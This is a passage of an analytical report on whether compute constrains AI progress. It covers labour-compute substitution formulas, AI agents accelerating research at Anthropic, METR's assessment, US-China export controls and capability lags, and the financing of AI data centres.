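The opposite assumption is that the scarcer input sets the pace. If a laboratory has just enough chips to test the ideas its staff produce, extra chips would sit idle and extra ideas would have to wait for testing. The truth could also lie between the two assumptions, as in the formula S = k / (0.55/L + 0.45/R), where L and R both start at 1. The table shows how much faster progress becomes under each assumption.

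| Change | L^0.55 × R^0.45 | In-between formula | Scarcer input sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the compute | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 10 times the labour | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1,000 times the labour | 45 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 10 times both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Greenblatt's formula and the in-between one give similar results for small changes, with 10% more labour producing about 5% more progress in both. They give very different results if AI agents supply a thousand times today's labour while the number of chips stays the same. Anyone who expects a software intelligence explosion has to believe something close to the first column.

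The history of AI is little help in judging which column is right, because laboratories have added people and chips together, and all three formulas give the same answer when both inputs grow in step. Cases where only one input changed would be better evidence. A company could give extra chips to randomly chosen teams and see whether they discover more. It could also record what happens when it starts using a better agent while research compute stays flat.

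Spending records might also help show how easily chips can replace people, since a company that can easily make the switch should do so when chips get cheaper. But the prices of chips and labour are hard to establish. Some laboratories get their chips through deals with investors, perhaps not at market prices, and pay staff largely in shares that have become hundreds of times more valuable.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that experts disagree wildly about whether compute would block the feedback loop, and calls for deliberate tests. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask AI companies to publish how they divide their research budgets among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces, which the companies could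 do now.

### What published innovations cost to discover

Many of the methods in current models came from small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the original researchers used for each. The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold more than a million times higher.

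Nine of the 36 took almost no operations. They perform the same calculation more efficiently, so nobody had to train a whole model to check the result. Some still needed a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, a way to spread training over many chips, required the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett then estimated that researchers could still have made about half of the innovations if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. He concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

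Barnett did not weigh the innovations by importance, so half of them may not account for half of the progress. The Transformer is well under either limit, and Gundlach and colleagues credit it with most of the efficiency gained up to 2023. They also found that its advantage is small in small runs, so discovering it with little compute would have been much less useful to anyone who could not then train a large model.

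The compute used per innovation has also been rising, by about 2.5-fold a year if innovations that took almost no operations are excluded. That is much faster than chips have become cheaper. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A compute limit at that level could slow research, though it would still be 10 to 100 times below what frontier training runs used in 2025.

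Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported in their final papers. If 100 ideas fail for each one that works, and each takes about the same compute to test, a discovery requires about 100 times more compute than he counted. He also left out reinforcement learning, everything that closed laboratories keep secret, and most of the later tests at larger scale, which take nearly all the compute in the invented example above. But he could also have overestimated the compute needed, since researchers with few chips would design smaller experiments and stop the hopeless ones sooner. The study is good evidence that valuable ideas can come from a modest laboratory, but much weaker evidence that a company could stay at the frontier with little research compute, because such a company has to find out which of many ideas still work in a very large model.

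### What AI agents already do

Programming has changed the most. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

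Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if coding agents lead to eight times as much code, and each line is as good and as concise as before, then under standard economic assumptions the agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

Staff put the effect higher. In March 2026, 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt considered that very unlikely, and Anthropic also expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

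Controlled tests are more reliable than such impressions, but they cover narrower work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. METR randomly gave them one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The speed-up over working without AI is presumably larger, since the pilot compared Fable 5 only with an older model.

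Anthropic runs a similar test without people. It gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks for the fastest version that still works correctly. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The agents have also carried out a research project with little guidance. Anthropic asked them to work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and the best the stronger model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, and the compute cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment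 and shared their findings with each other. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This shows that the models are improving at this too, but not that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly.

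### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published the fullest outside examination of these agents' overall effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, up to 29 October, and put in about as much time as 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

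METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's own capability index. Scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

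The figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the released models alone would be consistent with a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

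METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

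Readers cannot check the 80% figure. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic removed evidence including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises the redactions.

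METR did use its access to contradict Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. These disagreements make it less likely that METR simply adopted Anthropic's view of itself, though they don't supply the missing evidence.

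### How much of the acceleration came from extra chips

If AI really doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up research labour by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who is at METR but did not take part in the assessment, works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose better methods and larger training runs each used to contribute half of the progress, and the runs keep growing as before. Better methods then have to arrive three times as fast to double the total (1.5 + 0.5 = 2). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

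Labour is also only one of the inputs to better methods. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so research labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive to make progress two to three times as fast. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each new one takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

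These figures assume that research compute was growing no faster than before. If it had risen as much as labour, both would have to increase only two- or threefold. Tadepalli, replying to METR, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion, because researchers whom AI makes several times faster produce more ideas than the old number of chips can test.

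If AI multiplies labour by K and Anthropic also multiplies research compute by K, progress rises by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, with 55% of the credit going to labour and 45% to compute. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44%, less than half, to AI and 36% to the extra chips. The remaining 20% is due to other causes. METR's finding does not contradict this, because it concerns only training compute.

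Tadepalli infers the extra chips from what a sensible company would have done, which weakens the argument. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that the calculation also assumes an additional chip costs the same however many Anthropic already uses. If Anthropic had to take chips away from paying customers, each one would cost more than the last, and it would have added fewer. By Tadepalli's numbers, though, the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute for AI's share to reach 80%.

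*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But spending was already growing fourfold a year when progress was slower, so that growth alone cannot explain why the pace of progress doubled. Tadepalli's explanation works only if research compute grew faster than before, perhaps because Anthropic gave research a larger share of its chips.

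How developers divide their compute is therefore the important factor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced public figures on how the company allocates its compute, and measures of how much research work AI does and how well people oversee it. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if developers agree on a slower pace. If published regularly, such figures could show whether growth in research compute actually accelerated.

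The disagreement between METR and Tadepalli may also be smaller than the gap between their percentages. If Anthropic added chips because AI had made them more useful, then AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too, and 80% could be a fair description of AI's share. Tadepalli's split is more useful to a government that wants to know what a limit on research compute would do. If AI made labour three times as productive and Anthropic tripled its research compute, better methods would arrive three times as fast. With research compute frozen, they would arrive only 1.8 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, so the limit would prevent a large part of the acceleration but not all of it.

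### Whether compute can buy research

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for the feedback loop between better methods and more capable AI to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips:

a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Here a describes how existing methods affect the discovery of new ones, b how AI's abilities affect that discovery, and c how better methods affect AI's abilities. In most industries a is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. If a were 0.5, b × c would have to exceed 0.5 to make up for it. A shortage of chips for experiments would lower b, because even clever agents achieve little if they can't test their ideas.

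Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the available data that, for AI progress to sustain itself by speeding up AI research, each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make that research at least 15% more productive. Their rough figure since the launch of coding agents is 9%. Over the 14 points that the best models gain in a year, 9% compounds to about 3.3 times the productivity and 15% to about 7 times. By this estimate AI progress does not yet sustain itself, but they think the gain per point has been rising recently and do not rule out that it could soon be large enough. They add that even fully automating AI research might not be enough if ideas become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them.

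Until AI research is fully automated, the work people still have to do limits how fast research can go. Suppose choosing the question and judging the result take a tenth of the time a researcher spends on a project, and agents do the rest instantly. The researcher can then complete ten times as many projects, and adding more agents would not raise that number. If research compute stayed the same, progress would be 3.5 times as fast as before, according to Greenblatt's formula.

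If agents could also do the last tenth, this ceiling would disappear, and labour would become another use of compute. Under the same formula, a laboratory would do best to use 55% of its research chips to run agents and 45% for experiments, and ten times the chips would give ten times the progress. Human research would no longer be a separate condition for AGI, and compute would matter even more.

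Anthropic argues that much of the remaining human work may matter less than people think, because ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. This argument is plausible for the next few improvements to current methods. It is less convincing if AGI needs another idea as important as the Transformer, since Anthropic itself considers it unclear whether today's training methods can produce the judgment to find one.

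Human researchers are therefore still a separate requirement in December 2026, but for a smaller part of the work than a year earlier. A company with plenty of chips and no experienced researchers could already buy most of its programming and many of its experiments, but it would still have to hire people to choose the problems and decide which results to trust.

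## What comparing chip-rich and chip-poor developers shows

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, so comparing developers in the two countries is close to an experiment on how much AI depends on compute. Chinese developers should trail American ones if AI needs a great deal of compute, and the companies with the most chips should have the best models if compute is enough by itself. But the chips weren't distributed at random, and developers who are short of them have found several ways around the shortage.

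### The export controls in late 2026

American companies are not allowed to sell their most advanced AI chips to China. The main concession is Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip from an earlier generation. In December 2025, President Trump decided to let Chinese companies buy it under licence. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, concluded that these sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of compute in the short term. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, estimated that data centres with Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, have a 1.5-fold advantage in training. A Chinese developer with H200s could therefore build an equally capable training supercomputer for about 50% more money.

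Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they could not legally buy. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify who uses their machines (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Chipmakers also need new licences to sell to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get these licences (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

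A week later, Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. These measures are too recent to explain how good Chinese models were in 2026, because developers trained nearly all of those models while renting abroad was still legal.

### The size of the gap

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, puts the American advantage over China at about 9 to 1. Other estimates are a little lower. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. Rhodium Group counts all the compute Chinese firms can use, wherever it is, and projects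 a ratio of 6 or 7 to 1 for 2027 if enforcement stays loose.

China makes few advanced chips. Feith, a China specialist who testified to Congress in June 2026, cited IFP's estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips that year, against about 6.9 million for the United States. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, has said that China is "right behind us". Blablová and Rahman of Epoch AI agree that Chinese hardware is improving quickly, but point out that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia.

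The gap between individual laboratories is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that both countries divide their chips among many companies. A single project can use only its owner's chips. The ratio also depends on which companies one compares. AI Futures Project estimates that in 2025 OpenAI had 5–10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek had barely 1%.

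Parrack expects 3.5 times the compute to make research only about 1.9 times as fast. More chips let a laboratory run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, but research is hard to do in parallel. Many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and teams that work side by side often find the same things. The two figures fit a square-root rule:

research speed = (compute ratio)^0.5, and 3.5^0.5 ≈ 1.9

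Under this rule, a laboratory needs four times the compute to work twice as fast. Greenblatt's formula gives a similar speedup of about 1.8 times if the extra compute goes only into experiments. Parrack's comparison assumes that both laboratories use equally capable AI, so a laboratory with better models would gain more.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its model V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 the following month. Its free app quickly topped the download rankings, and some commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", according to IFP. In its technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. Many people took this to be the cost of building a frontier model from scratch, and on 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

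DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours that training took on Nvidia's H800s by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining accounted for 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts for 119,000, and later training for 5,000.

The $5.6 million covers one successful training run. DeepSeek said in the same report that it had left out earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of owning the hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would cost about $60 million to buy at roughly $30,000 each. The $5.6 million also leaves out R1's additional training, which DeepSeek later put at only $294,000 in chip time.

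DeepSeek also had many chips when it began. It grew out of High-Flyer, an investment fund that used AI to trade. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, High-Flyer went from 100 chips in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019, then spent roughly $180 million on two data centres. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had as many chips at the time. The H800 was a product of weak export controls. Nvidia designed it to comply with the first American rules and could legally sell it to China until October 2023.

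RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. A company that already owns a few thousand good chips can still train one excellent model, but it will have more trouble testing many ideas, serving millions of users and training the next model at the same time. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, seems to agree. IFP quotes him as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

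V3 was still an achievement. It did better on most benchmarks than Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model from five months earlier, and its pretraining took less than a tenth as much compute, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter and token. DeepSeek therefore showed that a good team could match a wasteful competitor with far less training compute, but not that a company could do this without a large stock of chips.

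### How far behind the chip-poor developers are

Most measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison can reasonably stand in for one between the countries, though some Chinese companies also have closed models.

The lag in general ability is short. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on Epoch's capability index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

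In hacking, which several institutes test closely because of the danger, the lag is somewhat longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for earlier models. The two reports used different tests, so they don't show whether the lag grew or shrank between summer and autumn.

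A lag of months can also hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* recounts that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and claimed it was comparable to the best American models. British and American government evaluators then gave it 41 tasks that involved breaking into software. The leading American models took full control in 20 of them, while neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 did so in any, The Decoder reports.

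By December a successor had caught up with one of those American companies. In *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, Martin (2026) describes how AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 by having them attack simulated company networks with no human defenders. On a small network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos fell just short. There were too few attempts to show that Kimi is better, but the results do show that it is close. Neither broke into AISI's most difficult network, although two newer OpenAI models had, and AISI still puts the usual lag at four to seven months.

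Estimates for China as a whole tend to be higher. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts the American lead at six to nine months. All of these figures compare released models. American companies have stronger unreleased models, and Chinese companies may too, so the gap between their best models could be wider or narrower than the gap between their released ones.

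It is surprising that the lag isn't growing quickly. If one laboratory does research 1.9 times as fast as another and nothing else matters, two that start level will be almost six months apart after one year and about 17 months apart after three. A different calculation fits the evidence better. Suppose a follower can use the leader's methods soon after the leader does, and only has to wait until efficiency has improved enough to make up for its smaller supply of compute. Then

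delay in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

The table applies this to a compute ratio of 3.5, using three of the earlier efficiency estimates. The last column shows how much longer the follower would have to wait if it also lost half its compute.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay with 3.5 times less compute | Extra delay if the follower's compute halves |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 8.4 months | 4.6 months |
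| 16-fold | 5.4 months | 3.0 months |
| 60-fold | 3.7 months | 2.0 months |

The delays in the middle column are close to the measured lags of four to nine months. Some of the agreement may be luck, because the compute ratio and the efficiency gains are both very uncertain. But the formula also explains why a lag can stay about the same for years, since the lag depends on the ratio between the two developers' compute, not on how much either has. The formula works only if good methods keep spreading from leaders to followers.

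### Copying, borrowed chips and the advantage of following

One way solutions spread between developers is distillation. A company can open accounts with an American developer, send its model a huge number of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering the same solutions through reinforcement learning.

*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of training on American models. It adds that analysts do not think this is the only explanation for the companies' progress. The Decoder suggests that copying might explain Kimi K3's uneven results. A model trained on another model's answers learns little about questions the other refuses, and American companies block most requests for help with break-ins. Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to explain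 this way because Anthropic restricts access to Mythos. Moonshot could not easily have collected many of Mythos's answers, though it could have learned from other American models.

Copying especially helps followers, because the leader has nobody better to copy. Most other ways of saving compute help every developer. Epoch AI notes that a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if both sides gain equally from the same method. DeepSeek has published methods that American laboratories with more chips can also use, including one that reduces the memory a model needs for long texts and one that reduces the computing resources needed for reinforcement learning.

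Chinese developers also have more compute than legal sales to China suggest. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data that point to about $3 billion worth of chips smuggled through Malaysia. Rhodium Group estimates that if the US strictly enforced its rules on smuggling and remote access and stopped H200 sales, the gap in 2027 would double from 6:1 to 12:1. That implies that Chinese firms would otherwise get about half their compute that year through those channels. If so, Chinese models are poor evidence that developers can do without American chips, because Chinese developers depend on so many of them.

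All of this makes it hard to tell how well a developer would do with little compute and no help. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese AI capability into a part that rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, copied outputs, espionage and similar means. Nobody has measured how large each part is. A follower also saves effort legally, because it knows that an ability is possible and can avoid the leader's mistakes.

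Other differences make the need for compute look larger than it is. Brookings notes that Chinese start-ups are short of capital as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on its AI build-out in 2025. Chinese companies and officials also put more emphasis on efficiency and everyday use of AI, so some developers may not be trying as hard to build the world's most capable model. Wang observes that Chinese researchers move to American laboratories partly because they will have more compute. A shortage of chips can therefore cause a shortage of researchers, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

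### Chip-rich developers that do not lead

Google's results suggest that having the most compute is not enough to secure a lead. AI Futures Project described Google in 2025 as probably the most compute-rich American company, with about 15% of the world's advanced compute. Yet in October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch AI's index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's new Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. This was the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. Its 8-point lead over Argon is as large as the average gap between closed and open-weight models earlier in the year.

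xAI's record is more mixed. In 2025 IFP called Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, the largest compute cluster in the world. That July xAI released Grok 4, which led several benchmarks only two years after the company was founded. So a new company with enormous numbers of chips and well-known methods could join the leading developers very quickly. But none of the four models that Mantell and Stewart place at or near the top in October 2026 came from xAI.

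None came from Meta either. By outside estimates, both companies have carried out some of the largest training runs, so they have been using their chips. Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, and the company postponed the largest of them. It then offered researchers from other laboratories unusually high pay to join a new group, which suggests that Meta did not see a lack of chips as its main problem.

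Microsoft, which spends more than almost any other company but has no top model, is a less useful example because it rents much of its capacity to OpenAI and other customers. Meta also needs many of its chips for advertising and social media. A fair test would compare how much compute each company uses for research and training, but companies rarely publish that. There is also some evidence that scale helps, since GPT-6 Astra, joint first in October, has the highest estimated training compute of any model. Still, Google, xAI and Meta have all had more than enough chips to train a leading model, and in late 2026 none of them has one.

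### Catching up, leading and wide use

A moderate supply of chips seems to be enough to catch up. Developers with perhaps a third of a leading laboratory's compute have repeatedly reached its level within four to nine months, helped by published methods and probably by the leader's outputs. A developer therefore doesn't need a large stock of chips to reach AGI eventually, if somebody else gets there first and followers can still learn from them. The evidence doesn't cover developers with a hundredth of the compute, or a world where leaders keep their methods and models to themselves.

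The new American rules may soon provide a better test. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could reach nine months as the controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. The formula above gives a similar estimate, since a follower that lost half its compute would fall another two to five months behind. A much larger increase in the lag would suggest that borrowed chips and copied outputs had mattered more than efficiency. If the lag stayed at six months despite strict enforcement, the case for the controls would be considerably weaker.

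To lead, however, a developer does seem to need a great deal of compute, at least for now, though compute is plainly not sufficient. No developer short of chips has held first place on the general index in 2026, and Anthropic, which trains unusually efficiently, also has one of the world's largest supplies. The value of a lead depends on what happens when AI takes over AI research. Rhodium Group describes the main disagreement behind the controls as whether full automation gives the frontrunner a decisive advantage or has gradual effects. If a laboratory can turn chips directly into research, the leader may pull away and a six-month lag could become impossible to close. But Parrack warns that a rival could wipe out most of a lead overnight by stealing a model's parameters.

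Wide use depends on chips most directly, because every answer takes computation. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China one, and each spends half a unit on research. By Parrack's calculation, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run AI and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1, even if their models were equally good. But Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, describes how data centres full of American chips also serve Chinese open-weight models to customers around the world. A developer with few chips can therefore still reach a large market on machines that other companies bought.

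## How investment becomes computing capacity, and whether it can last

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A dollar buys only about 30% more AI computation each year, so most of that growth came from spending more. Whether the growth can continue depends on how long investors are willing to pay and how quickly suppliers can deliver chips and electricity.

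### From money to working chips

Customers, shareholders and lenders pay for data centres, often through several companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Most have paid for new sites mainly out of profits from their other businesses, though Oracle has relied on debt. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, using income from customers and money from investors. A landlord can use a long lease to get a bank loan to cover the cost of the next building.

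In 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Goldman Sachs conference that AI "requires a lot of capital to be successful". She defined AGI as AI that can take on most of the valuable work people do, and said that to turn money into computing capacity, a company has to find a site and a power supply, put up the buildings, and buy and install the chips.

A developer can skip these steps by renting chips that are already running. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. Renting gives the developer capacity immediately but does not increase the world's supply of computing power.

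### The cost and building time of one data centre

*The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's GB200 chips. Such a data centre would be large, but about a tenth the size of the biggest AI sites of early 2026. It would cost about $5 billion at Stargate's planned price of $500 billion for about 10 gigawatts. The table gives the study's other estimates for the United States.

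| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Chips and other computing equipment | 70–80% of the building cost |
| Approval to first operation, with gas turbines on site | 18 months |
| Approval to first operation, with power from the grid | 30 months |
| First operation to full capacity | About 12 months |
| Income at full capacity, while the chips are new | Nearly $200 million a month |
| Electricity | Less than 5% of revenue |
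| Loss from opening a year late | $543 million |
| Loss if electricity prices double | $441 million |

The income estimate assumes that a chip earns $10 an hour and is busy 70% of the time, which comes to about $5,100 a month. At that rate, $200 million a month corresponds to almost 40,000 chips. Large customers with long contracts usually pay less than $10 an hour. Prices also fall as better chips come out, and the study assumes that the owner replaces the chips every four years.

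Electricity costs little by comparison. Supplying the data centre with 100 megawatts all year at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $66 million, roughly what it earns in ten days. A late opening costs much more because the owner loses months of income while the chips are most valuable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a company should be willing to pay at least twice the usual American price for power if doing so lets it open a year sooner.

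Building times differ a lot between countries. The study puts the time from approval to first operation at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, not counting any delays from the war with Iran, 34 months in Britain and 42 in Germany. Its estimates outside the United States are based on few completed projects. Some sites open much faster than average. OpenAI, for example, switched on the first phase of its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, after 13 months.

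An average American project that wins approval in December 2026 will therefore start work around the end of 2028 and reach full capacity a year later. The compute that developers have now reflects decisions made a year or more ago. If investors lost confidence tomorrow, new capacity would keep opening for some time. But the chips usually arrive last and make up most of the cost, so an owner can still save a lot by stopping after the building is up.

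### How much companies are spending

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together they plan to spend up to $740 billion, 80% more than in 2025. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total for five technology companies at up to $828 billion. Mantell and Stewart reported in June that spending was on course to pass $1 trillion in 2027.

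Companies have promised to spend far more in later years. 凤凰网's *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Bloomberg collected, puts the future commitments of these four companies and Oracle at more than $3 trillion. About $1.3 trillion is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet's commitments grew almost eightfold in a year, to over $1 trillion.

The $3 trillion figure combines bills due soon with leases of up to 30 years. It includes energy, some of Meta's consumer hardware and content licences, but leaves out existing leases and debts, so it is not a forecast of spending on AI chips. It still shows considerable confidence, because these are contracts that would be expensive to break.

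The companies can no longer pay for all this from their current business. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that the five companies' combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow (the cash their businesses bring in) in the third quarter. This had happened by the end of October, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). They now have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the difference. Oracle expects its cash flow after investment to be negative until 2028, and relies partly on credit from suppliers and advance payments from customers.

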